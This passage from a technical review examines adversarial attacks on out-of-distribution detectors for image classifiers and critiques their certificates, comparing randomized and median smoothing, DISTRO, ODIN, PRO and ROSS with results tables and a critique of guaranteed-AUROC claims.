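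### Why more noise helps and hurts

For a given perturbation, a higher noise level brings the two percentiles closer to the median. With a perturbation of 0.25, a noise level of 0.25 gives the 16th and 84th percentiles, and a noise level of 0.5 gives the 31st and 69th. But the scores also change with the noise level, and they usually vary more when the copies are noisier.

If the noisy scores are roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation $s$, then by the lemma the median can move by at most $s\,\epsilon/\sigma$ in either direction. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ therefore tightens the bound only if $s$ less than doubles.

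The noise also obscures the content of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at several noise levels and reported the best one for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that the label stays the same within that radius.

| Noise level | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at the radii where this level was best |
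|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Larger images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels are similar, so the eye or a network can average over them. At the same noise level, an object is easier to recognise in a 224 × 224 photograph than in a 56 × 56 version of it.

Noise causes an additional problem for an OOD detector, because a noisy photograph of a truck doesn't closely resemble the clean training photographs. Even without an attacker, noise can lower the scores of ID images and bring them closer to those of OOD images. Stoica and colleagues found a trade-off between clean and attacked AUROC when they varied the noise level in ROSS.

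Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem for classifiers by training the network on noisy images. The theorem doesn't require such training, but without it the votes are often too divided for a useful radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calls this dependence a serious limitation, because training on noise lowers accuracy on clean images and smoothing is then no longer a purely post-hoc defence. Median smoothing has the same limitation, since an operator can calculate valid bounds for any already trained detector, but they may be too wide to certify much.

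Chiang and colleagues smoothed YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, without retraining it, and put a denoising network in front to remove most of the added noise. On unaltered photographs, average precision, a standard measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections, fell from 48.66% to about 32% with the denoiser and 9.49% without it. The guaranteed average precision was only 4.18% for perturbations of up to 0.36 at a noise level of 0.25, a ratio at which the bounds are the 7th and 93rd percentiles. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by just 1.1 percentage points. They concluded that the bound was probably quite loose, though the attack used only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies.

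## A noise-based certificate for OOD detection, 2021 to 2023

Chiang and colleagues used their median lemma only for object detection, but it applies to any score. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues applied smoothing to networks that recognise OOD inputs by estimating their own uncertainty. In 2023, the DISTRO method put a denoising network in front of ProoD's classifier and reported a guaranteed AUROC based on noise. The theorem behind that figure is correct, but the figure probably doesn't measure what its name suggests.

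### Smoothing a model's own uncertainty

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class. A Dirichlet-based model outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ per class, and these numbers define a distribution over the class probabilities. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each class an expected probability of 50%. But (1, 1) means any split is equally plausible, while (50, 50) means the split is almost certainly close to even. This difference is meant to separate an unfamiliar image from a familiar but ambiguous one. The usual score is the differential entropy, which is low when the distribution is concentrated.

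An attacker can change this score as easily as the others. Kopetzki and colleagues tested four such models with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to AUROC except that its chance level depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs. For PostNet, this area fell from 81.8% to 22.4% when PGD altered the ID images at a radius of 0.5, and to 23.3% when it altered the OOD images.

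The first version of the paper, from 2020, also contains a certificate. An entropy threshold labels each noisy copy of an image "ID" or "OOD", and the majority label has a certified radius. The table shows the percentage of images that each normally trained model identified correctly with a certificate.

| Model | Noise 0.1, ID images | Noise 0.1, OOD images | Noise 0.5, ID images | Noise 0.5, OOD images |
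|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| PostNet | 23.6 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DDNet | 63.7 | 27.9 | 53.0 | 77.6 |
| EvNet | 53.2 | 54.9 | 13.1 | 94.3 |

At a noise level of 0.5, PriorNet accepted every image as ID, while PostNet flagged every image as OOD. A detector that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, so each had excellent certificates for the kind of image it classified correctly. But PostNet's errors were also certified, with an average radius of 1.30 for the ID images it flagged as OOD. Kopetzki and colleagues call such certified errors worse than adversarial examples.

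A likely cause is that noise shifts the scores of all images, while the threshold stays where it worked best on the validation set. Training on noisy images helped. At a noise level of 0.5, PostNet then certified 65.3% of the ID images and 73.2% of the OOD images, but no setting did equally well on both.

The published 2021 version uses median smoothing, which bounds the score without a threshold. Kopetzki and colleagues report that smoothing made the models significantly more robust, while adversarial training had only a minor effect. However, Meinke and colleagues note that the models' detection AUROC was well below the state of the art even without an attack.

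### Removing the noise before classifying

Smoothing works poorly on a network that hasn't trained on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022, called diffusion denoised smoothing. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image.
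2. Find the step $t$ at which the diffusion model expects this much noise, using $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, and multiply the image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to match the model's scale. For a noise level of 0.25, this factor is 0.97.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Pass the estimate to the classifier.

The classifier needs no retraining, and the smoothing theorem still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single network. The denoiser runs only once because, with repeated steps, the diffusion model starts to fill in its own details and information about the original image is lost.

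That is a particular danger for a detector, because a denoiser could remove the features that make an input unfamiliar. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) demonstrates this with photographs of manufactured products, where the detector has to find defects. The researchers cleaned each photograph with a multi-step diffusion method before a standard detector scored it. With 5 steps, AUROC was 93.2% on unaltered photographs and 22.7% under attack. With 100 steps, it was 78.7% and 53.2%. With 300 steps, both figures were lower than with 100. No number of steps both removed the attack and left the defects intact.

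### How DISTRO combines its three parts

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Franco, Korth and colleagues built DISTRO from three components, each meant to fix a different weakness.

- **A one-step diffusion denoiser** sits in front of the main classifier and removes much of an attacker's perturbation. It mainly protects the classification of ID images, but also makes it harder to raise the classifier's confidence on OOD images.
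- **A standard OOD detector** handles unaltered OOD images. This can be MSP on an existing classifier or a classifier trained for detection. The tests used ProoD's main classifier, which had trained with outlier exposure.
- **A certified discriminator**, also taken from ProoD, estimates the probability that the input is in-distribution and provides the guarantee against attacks on OOD images.

The discriminator runs on the original image, in parallel with the denoiser. DISTRO then combines the outputs as ProoD does, except that the classifier's probabilities come from the denoised image. It weights these probabilities by the discriminator's estimate and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the classes.

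Suppose an attack on the house number raises the main classifier's confidence to 0.95, and the discriminator gives the attacked image a 0.6 probability of being in-distribution. ProoD's combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.61. If the denoiser removes enough of the perturbation to lower the classifier's confidence to 0.4, the combined confidence falls to 0.28.

### DISTRO under attack

Franco and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and averaged their results over OOD datasets that included easy ones such as random noise. The attacks altered only the OOD images, with a budget of 0.01 per pixel value. The last column gives the guarantee from interval bound propagation at the same budget. All figures are percentages.

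| Method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01 | 94.56 | 24.52 | 0.00 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.53 | 98.78 | 37.91 | 0.00 |
| ACET | 91.48 | 97.24 | 93.01 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 92.33 | 98.82 | 44.65 | 0.00 |
| GOOD | 90.13 | 93.12 | 78.11 | 57.52 |
| ProoD | 95.46 | 98.72 | 64.22 | 59.56 |
| DISTRO | 95.47 | 98.72 | 83.24 | 59.53 |

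The denoiser added 19 points to ProoD's AUROC under attack. ACET scored higher still, but its classification accuracy was four points lower. When the threshold accepted 95% of ID images, DISTRO accepted 34.56% of the attacked OOD images and ProoD accepted 86.49%.

The guaranteed AUROC did not improve, because it depends on the discriminator, not the denoiser. The worst-case AUROC at this budget is therefore between 59.56% and 64.22% for ProoD, and between 59.53% and 83.24% for DISTRO. Some of the apparent gain may come from the denoiser's randomness, which Franco and colleagues acknowledge makes standard attacks much less effective. They tested classification with a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, but for the OOD scores they kept the attack settings from the ProoD paper, whose models were not random.

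The gain was also smaller when Franco and colleagues retrained every method with a ResNet-18 and gave those that needed outliers the same 50,000 images. The table compares AUROC under attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, pre-trained | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-100, pre-trained | CIFAR-100, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 93.01 | 65.21 | 27.68 | 52.49 |
| ProoD | 64.22 | 64.61 | 43.81 | 49.16 |
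| DISTRO | 83.24 | 71.70 | 62.77 | 51.89 |

DISTRO's lead over ProoD shrank from 19 points to 7 on CIFAR-10 and to less than 3 on CIFAR-100, where ACET was slightly ahead. The pre-trained ProoD and DISTRO models already used a ResNet-18, so a change of architecture can't explain their results. The different outliers and training set-up probably do. (One entry in the retrained comparison must be a mistake. It gives ATOM a guaranteed AUROC of 97.63% and an attacked AUROC of 62.79% at the same budget, but no attack can push AUROC below a valid guarantee.)

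The denoiser clearly improved classification accuracy under attack. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255, DISTRO had 73.34% accuracy and ProoD had 2.69%. At 8/255, DISTRO had 27.14% and ProoD had zero.

The effect on unaltered images is less clear. DISTRO's accuracy of 95.47% matches ProoD's. But when Franco and colleagues smoothed DISTRO over 10,000 noisy copies of each image at a noise level of 0.12, only 82.77% of the test images were correctly labelled and certified at any positive radius. At a noise level of 0.25, this fell to 65.63%. If DISTRO had been 95.47% accurate on single noisy copies at a level of 0.12, it would have labelled a majority of copies correctly for at least 90% of the images. The tests on unaltered images must therefore have used weaker noise, so their results don't describe the smoothed network that the certificate covers.

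### The theorem

Let $G(x)$ be the average of the classifier's probabilities over noisy copies of $x$, and let $p$ be the largest of these averages, i.e. the smoothed confidence. If $p$ is above one half, then for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, Franco and colleagues prove that

$$\max_y\, G(x+\delta)_y \;\leq\; p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

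The proof bounds how steeply the smoothed confidence can change. A result known as Stein's lemma gives the gradient of an average over Gaussian noise:

$$\nabla G(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\, F(x+\delta)\right], \qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $F$ is the original classifier's probability for one class. The slope of $G$ in any direction is the average of $F$ times the noise component in that direction, divided by $\sigma^2$. Since $F$ lies between 0 and 1, the slope can't exceed the average absolute size of that component divided by $\sigma^2$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this limit is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$. A function whose slope is limited in this way is called Lipschitz continuous. Over a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, $\sigma$ cancels and the confidence can rise by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$,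 which is the second term of the bound.

The argument is valid, but its bound is loose. The noise averages to zero in every direction, so subtracting $1/2$ from $F$ doesn't change the gradient. The shifted values are at most $1/2$ in absolute value, which halves the slope limit. The vote-share bound is tighter still, and at the theorem's radius it equals $\Phi(2\,\Phi^{-1}(p))$.

| Smoothed confidence $p$ | Radius at noise level 0.12 | DISTRO's bound | Vote-share bound |
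|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.081 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 1.92 | 0.99 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so DISTRO's bound is uninformative once $p$ passes about 0.66. The radius at that point is 0.05, and an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image that far by changing every value in it by less than a quarter of a brightness step.

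### What the guaranteed AUROC measures

Franco and colleagues used this theorem to calculate a second guaranteed AUROC, for $\ell_2$ perturbations. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image at a noise level of 0.12, applied the bound to both ID and OOD images, and gave a score of 0 to every image whose $p$ was at most one half. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO reached 88.97%, compared with 52.36% for ProoD and 48.86% for ordinary training.

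The bound always rises with the smoothed confidence $p$, so replacing each image's confidence with its bound does not change how the images are ranked. AUROC depends only on this ranking. The reported figure therefore seems to be the AUROC of the smoothed confidence on unaltered images, with all confidences at or below one half treated as tied.

Suppose a truck image has a smoothed confidence of 0.60 and a house number image has 0.58. Their bounds are 0.80 and 0.74, so the pair counts as a guaranteed success. But the theorem does not rule out an attack that raises the house number's confidence to as much as 0.74, above the truck's 0.60.

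The zeros cause a similar problem. An image of a house number with a smoothed confidence of 0.45 gets a score of zero, the lowest possible, as if no attack could raise its confidence. By the vote-share bound, a perturbation half the size of the noise level might raise it to 0.65. The slope limit that Franco and colleagues use applies to every image, and the condition $p > 1/2$ is only needed to make the radius positive. They nevertheless explain the zeros by saying that Lipschitz continuity doesn't hold for such images.

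That radius comes from the majority vote and is the distance an image can move before its label might change. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski distinguish such a label certificate from a confidence certificate, which limits how much the confidence can change. An OOD detector needs a confidence certificate with the same radius for every image.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They state that they applied the bound to both kinds of image and accepted any radius above zero, and that the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ guarantees are not directly comparable. In a footnote, they suggest requiring a radius of at least $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ for an image with $d$ values, which would cover the whole $\ell_\infty$ budget. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of $\epsilon = 0.01$, the required radius is 0.55. At a noise level of 0.12, the certified radius is only about 0.38 even when 10,000 copies all agree,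 so no image could have met the requirement.

The 88.97% still shows that DISTRO can tell ID from OOD images under noise that leaves ordinary networks close to guessing, an ability that any useful noise-based certificate requires. But it shouldn't count as proof of robustness. It also affects the paper's main result, an average gain of about 13 points over earlier methods on CIFAR-10. That average covers thirteen measures, three of which rely on the $\ell_2$ bound. Without those three, DISTRO's average lead over ProoD falls from 13.0 to 7.4 points.

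### What a sound measure would compare

A sound figure for score-raising attacks would compare each ID image's unchanged smoothed confidence with an upper bound for each OOD image, as in the guaranteed AUROC for median smoothing. With one radius $r$ for all images, an OOD image with smoothed confidence $p$ could reach at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

A pair counts only if the ID image's confidence is above this value. The formula works for any $p$, so low-confidence OOD images no longer need to be assigned an arbitrary zero. With a finite number of noisy copies, the calculation should use a cautiously low estimate for the ID image and a cautiously high one for the OOD image. If both kinds of image are attacked, the ID confidence would need a matching lower bound.

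For example, with a noise level of 0.12, an attack within a radius of 0.06 can raise the score of a house-number image from $p = 0.2$ to at most 0.37. A truck image with a score of 0.60 still ranks higher, so the order of this pair is guaranteed.

Such a guarantee also requires many noisy copies. DISTRO passes each of its 10,000 copies through both a diffusion model and a classifier. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* trains a faster substitute to imitate the certificate. Its guarantee limits how often the substitute wrongly approves images on average, but does not cover each image individually.

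### Later certificates for anomaly detectors

The 2024 work on industrial defects comes closer to a sound measure. Its detector, AdvRAD, uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a photograph and produces an anomaly score, which is high for defective products. The researchers calculate a "certified AUC" over all possible thresholds, accounting for whether each decision has a certificate at a fixed $\ell_2$ radius.

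| Product and noise level | Unaltered | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.125 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Grid, 0.25 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Bottle, 0.125 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Bottle, 0.25 | 66.5 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 12.4 |

More noise helped detection on the grids but ruined it on the bottles, presumably because it hid the bottles' defects. The zeros appear wherever the radius is at least 1.6 times the noise level. This suggests there were too few noisy copies, since even 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of only about 1.5 times the noise level.

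The theorem needs a correction, though. It assumes that more than half of the noisy scores are above the threshold and concludes that their mean stays above it. If 60% of the scores are 1.1 and the rest are 0, most are above a threshold of 1, but the mean is 0.66. The assumption does imply that the median stays above the threshold, so a detector that used the median would have a valid certificate.

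*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extends smoothing to anomaly detection in time series, with a certificate for dynamic time warping, a distance that allows one series to stretch or shrink in time to match another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks of a given $\ell_\infty$ size with certificates whose $\ell_2$ radius is the same number. The paper warns that this is only a consistency check, because the $\ell_2$ certificate doesn't cover all the $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

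ROSS, the 2026 detector, takes the median of the noisy scores, so the median lemma would give valid bounds for that part of its calculation. Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical resistance to attacks, not a certificate. They don't mention DISTRO or the smoothed Dirichlet models in their review of related work.

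## Median smoothing with a stability bonus, 2025 to 2026

ROSS combines median smoothing with an older idea, that a detector can perturb each input and use the change in the score as evidence. ODIN, from 2017, moves every image one small step to raise its score. PRO, from 2025, moves it several steps to lower the score. Each gives some protection against one kind of attack and little against the other. ROSS uses random noise instead of directed steps, takes the median of the resulting scores, and adds a bonus for images whose scores vary little.

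### ODIN raises every score

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) starts from MSP and changes it in two ways. The first is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant $T$, often 1,000, before the softmax. For the logits 5, 1 and 0, this reduces MSP from 0.976 to 0.334, barely above the 1/3 that three equal logits would give. But a detector only needs to rank images, and at this temperature the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 4.5 here. Ordinary MSP is close to 1 for any large gap, which makes large gaps hard to distinguish.

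The second change is a small step on the image itself:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

Here $S(x;T)$ is the MSP score at temperature $T$. The detector runs one step of a score-raising attack on every input, then scores the result. To a first approximation, the step raises the logarithm of the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang and colleagues found that when an ID image and an OOD image have the same score, the ID image tends to have larger gradients. Its score therefore tends to rise more, which separates the two images.

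In their tests, ODIN was a large improvement. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as the OOD data, AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images that also passed fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Later results for ODIN were less favourable. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 82.87% for ODIN and 88.03% for plain MSP. One reason may be that Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset in the test, although they report that the choice of tuning data matters little. Some of their other OOD images also contained resizing artefacts that made them easy to detect, and OpenOOD leaves out the datasets with these images.

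Another reason is that a step towards higher scores also makes the classifier more confident about near-OOD images, as Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ID images already score high and have little room to rise, so the gap between the two can shrink.

### PRO lowers every score

Chen and colleagues' own method, PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection), goes the other way. It scores the image, takes a small step against the gradient of the score, scores the result, and repeats this $K$ times. The final score is the lowest one found:

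$$S_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \min\{S(x_0), S(x_1), \dots, S(x_K)\}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla S(x_t)\right)$$

If the scores along the way are 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.95, the PRO score is the minimum, 0.95. PRO uses the minimum because a step can overshoot and raise the score. Chen and colleagues saw this happen to many OOD images when the step was large.

PRO relies on OOD scores falling further than ID scores under the same perturbation. This seems to contradict the reasoning behind ODIN, which is that ID images tend to have larger gradients and so gain more from an upward step. They should then also lose more from a downward one. The two observations are probably compatible because Liang and colleagues compared images with equal scores, while Chen and colleagues compared typical ID and OOD images. In a typical ID image, the top class has a large lead, and the softmax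 is nearly flat when the lead is large. With two classes, cutting the lead from 10 logits to 9 lowers the confidence by less than 0.0001, while cutting it from 3 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.88.

On the standard OpenOOD network for CIFAR-10, PRO raised GEN's average AUROC from 90.30% to 91.79% and lowered its FPR95 from 41.04% to 29.60%. The AUROC gain was larger on a network trained to handle common image corruptions, rising from 92.14% to 95.00%. Chen and colleagues explain the link between robustness and PRO's gains with an argument about adversarial training. If training keeps the expected worst-case loss on ID images below $\mathcal{E}$, and the predicted class is correct, then the expected worst-case MSP is at least $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$. For example, a bound of 0.1 would guarantee an average worst-case MSP of at least 0.90. Most of the networks they tested were selected for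 resistance to corruptions, not attacks, so the argument doesn't strictly cover them.

PRO's benefit almost vanished on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, PRO changed GEN's AUROC from 80.23% to 80.32%, and on ImageNet it made GEN slightly worse on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation shifted ID scores more in networks with more classes, so ID images lost the stability that PRO relies on. ROSS relies on similar stability.

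### Why each method protects mainly one side

Stoica and colleagues tested both methods under attack. The table shows AUROC in per cent at a budget of 8/255, with PRO applied to fDBD.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ID scores lowered | CIFAR-10, OOD scores raised | CIFAR-100, ID scores lowered | CIFAR-100, OOD scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.89 | 3.76 | 18.46 | 5.73 |
| ODIN | 24.81 | 5.62 | 4.75 | 10.90 |
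| fDBD | 35.54 | 17.86 | 11.03 | 11.02 |
| PRO-fDBD | 54.11 | 19.62 | 15.18 | 9.31 |

PRO helped most when the attack lowered ID scores, probably because PRO also works by lowering the score of every image. It can lower the scores of the attacked ID images only a little further, but it still lowers those of the unattacked OOD images, which restores part of the gap between the two.

When the attack raises the scores of OOD images, PRO would have to reverse the increase, but its steps are too small. An example setting for GEN on CIFAR-10 is five steps of 0.001, so no pixel value changes by more than 0.005, while an attack at 8/255 can change it by up to 0.031. The difference is even larger in practice because PRO's steps apply to normalised pixel values. PRO also lowers the scores of unattacked ID images, which may be why it made fDBD slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

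The same reasoning applies in reverse to ODIN, which had a higher AUROC than MSP when the attack raised OOD scores and a lower one when the attack lowered ID scores. The differences were small on CIFAR-10. Stoica and colleagues also expect this pattern, but they swap two numbers in their text and so report the opposite for CIFAR-100 at 4/255. In their table, ODIN's AUROC was 27.76% when the attack lowered ID scores and 31.36% when it raised OOD scores.

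### How ROSS computes its score

Stoica and colleagues presented ROSS in June 2026 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. It works with any base score, needs no gradients, and leaves the network unchanged. For each input, it proceeds as follows:

1. **Add noise.** Make 25 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to each, with a noise level of 0.1.
2. **Score the copies.** Compute the base score, such as energy or GEN, for every copy.
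3. **Take the median.** This is the same quantity as in ordinary median smoothing.
4. **Measure the spread.** Compute the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the 25 scores.
5. **Add a bonus.** If the median is above a cut-off called $S_{95}$, increase the score by an amount that depends on how small the MAD is.

The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. The nine noisy energy scores used earlier for the house number have a median of 7.1. Their distances from it are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 11.4, so the MAD is 0.2. The standard deviation of the same scores is about 3.6, almost entirely because of the outlier.

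An operator calculates $S_{95}$ once, from ID images that the network did not train on. It is the 5th percentile of their median scores, so about 95% of ID images score above it. The final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\text{MAD}}\right)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and Stoica and colleagues use 0.05. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 2.

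| Median | MAD | Calculation | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 + 1 × (1 + 0.5) | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 + 1 × (1 + 0.1) | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | any | 1.5 + 0 | 1.5 |

The first two images have the same median, but the one with steadier scores now ranks higher. The third gets no bonus, however steady its scores are. Stoica and colleagues added this condition because some far-OOD images have low but very stable scores, and a bonus would make them look more familiar.

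They also tried dividing the median by the MAD. With GEN on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of only 39.02%, which they attribute to the MAD dominating the result. The sign of the score is probably partly responsible. GEN is never positive, so a median of −0.5 becomes −5 with a MAD of 0.1 and −1 with a MAD of 0.5, which gives the steadier image the lower score. ROSS avoids this because it multiplies a distance that is never negative, the distance above $S_{95}$.

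The bonus depends on the units of the score. If every energy score were ten times as large, the MAD would be too, and the term $\lambda/\text{MAD}$ would be a tenth as large. A value of 0.05 therefore means something different for MSP, which lies between 0 and 1, than for energy, which often exceeds 10.

The effect can be strong with MSP because confident images score very close to 1 on nearly every noisy copy, so their MAD can be tiny and their bonus very large. The ranking of images above the cut-off then depends mostly on the MAD. On CIFAR-10, ROSS with MSP had the same average FPR95 as the MAD used alone, 43.98%.

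### At the cut-off, ROSS is the plain median

Suppose an operator uses $S_{95}$ as the threshold and accepts an image if its ROSS score is at least $S_{95}$. There are two cases.

- If the median is below $S_{95}$, the second term of the formula is zero and the ROSS score equals the median. The detector flags the image.
- If the median is at or above $S_{95}$, the first term equals $S_{95}$ and the second can't be negative. The ROSS score is at least $S_{95}$, so the detector accepts the image.

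The detector therefore accepts exactly the images that it would accept using the median alone, and the same is true for any threshold below $S_{95}$. The MAD only reorders images whose median is already above the cut-off, so at this threshold all the protection against an attacker comes from median smoothing.

An operator who follows the common practice of accepting 95% of familiar images gets exactly this threshold, and could skip the MAD calculation without changing any decisions.

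The bonus can still affect AUROC, but only through pairs of images that are both above the cut-off. It affects FPR95 more, whose threshold usually lies above $S_{95}$ when OOD is the positive class.

Stoica and colleagues compared ROSS with the plain median on unaltered images for four base scores. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, averaged over the six OOD datasets.

| Base score | AUROC, plain median | AUROC, ROSS | FPR95, plain median | FPR95, ROSS |
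|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.25 | 84.19 | 47.25 | 43.98 |
| Energy | 87.49 | 84.42 | 53.10 | 45.95 |
| GEN | 83.73 | 84.72 | 53.79 | 45.77 |
| fDBD | 86.79 | 86.64 | 40.11 | 40.31 |

The plain median had a higher AUROC than ROSS for three of the four scores, most clearly for energy. ROSS had a lower FPR95 for three of the four, by 7 to 8 points for energy and GEN. The stability bonus seems to reduce false alarms at very strict thresholds but do little to improve the overall ranking.

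A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. With GEN on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.005 to 0.1 lowered FPR95 from 51.68% to 45.02%, but AUROC rose by less than one point. (The text recommends 0.01 or 0.02 for CIFAR-10, although 0.1 has the best averages in the table.)

### Results under attack

Stoica and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps, altering only the ID images or only the OOD images. The attack followed the gradient of the base score, not of ROSS. They also briefly tried an adaptive attack, which did less damage. Each cell below shows AUROC for the base score and then for ROSS, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

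| Base score | 2/255, ID lowered | 2/255, OOD raised | 4/255, ID lowered | 4/255, OOD raised | 8/255, ID lowered | 8/255, OOD raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.44 → 77.65 | 57.81 → 77.65 | 48.73 → 69.71 | 25.06 → 69.98 | 27.89 → 52.29 | 3.76 → 52.65 |
| Energy | 72.34 → 78.01 | 55.20 → 80.57 | 51.22 → 71.48 | 22.85 → 69.96 | 20.79 → 56.99 | 3.24 → 51.17 |
| GEN | 72.01 → 78.75 | 56.93 → 78.78 | 52.36 → 71.95 | 24.07 → 71.62 | 26.04 → 56.85 | 3.51 → 54.32 |
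| fDBD | 76.23 → 80.98 | 69.51 → 81.02 | 58.89 → 74.34 | 43.52 → 74.58 | 35.54 → 59.10 | 17.86 → 58.81 |

ROSS improved on the base score in every test. Unlike ODIN and PRO, it was also about equally effective against both kinds of attack. The noise has no preferred direction, and extreme scores on either side have little effect on the median.

ROSS remained a useful detector at 2/255 and 4/255 but was only slightly better than guessing at 8/255. The paper's headline gain of up to 40 points over earlier perturbation-based detectors comes from the 8/255 budget, where a score-raising attack left PRO-fDBD at 19.62% and ROSS-fDBD at 58.81%. ROSS-fDBD's FPR95 in the same test was 81.99%, so a threshold that catches 95% of the attacked OOD images would also flag about four in five untouched ID images.

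PRO was still better in some of the milder tests. When the attack lowered ID scores at 2/255, PRO-fDBD had an AUROC of 82.65%, compared with 80.98% for ROSS-fDBD.

CIFAR-100 was considerably harder.

| Base score | 2/255, ID lowered | 2/255, OOD raised | 4/255, ID lowered | 4/255, OOD raised | 8/255, ID lowered | 8/255, OOD raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.66 → 60.73 | 43.06 → 61.12 | 32.40 → 52.73 | 21.83 → 52.84 | 18.46 → 38.00 | 5.73 → 37.54 |
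| Energy | 48.83 → 62.96 | 47.35 → 63.96 | 20.47 → 56.44 | 22.73 → 57.56 | 2.11 → 43.78 | 5.23 → 43.92 |
| GEN | 49.92 → 63.24 | 47.02 → 64.19 | 23.24 → 56.66 | 23.29 → 57.69 | 3.69 → 43.73 | 5.87 → 43.94 |
| fDBD | 54.74 → 64.47 | 51.21 → 65.42 | 32.94 → 57.13 | 30.40 → 58.48 | 11.03 → 42.59 | 11.02 → 44.72 |

At 8/255, a score-raising attack reduced fDBD's AUROC to 11.02% without ROSS and 44.72% with it. An AUROC below 50% means that, even with ROSS, the detector ranked an attacked OOD image above an ID image more than half the time. None of the four base scores reached 50% at this budget.

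These tables omit the plain median, so they don't show how much the bonus contributes under attack. They also omit the number of attacked OOD images that would pass at the fixed threshold $S_{95}$, which an operator would most want to know.

The median lemma can't provide a guarantee at these budgets either. A change of 2/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.43, more than four times the noise level of 0.1. At 8/255, the $\ell_2$ size is 17 times the noise level. In both cases, the lemma's two percentiles are so close to 0 and 100 that the bounds are almost uninformative.

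### The noise level and its trade-off

ROSS's results depend heavily on the noise level. Stoica and colleagues tested four noise levels with GEN on CIFAR-10. The table shows AUROC in per cent for unaltered images and for attacks that raise the scores of OOD images.

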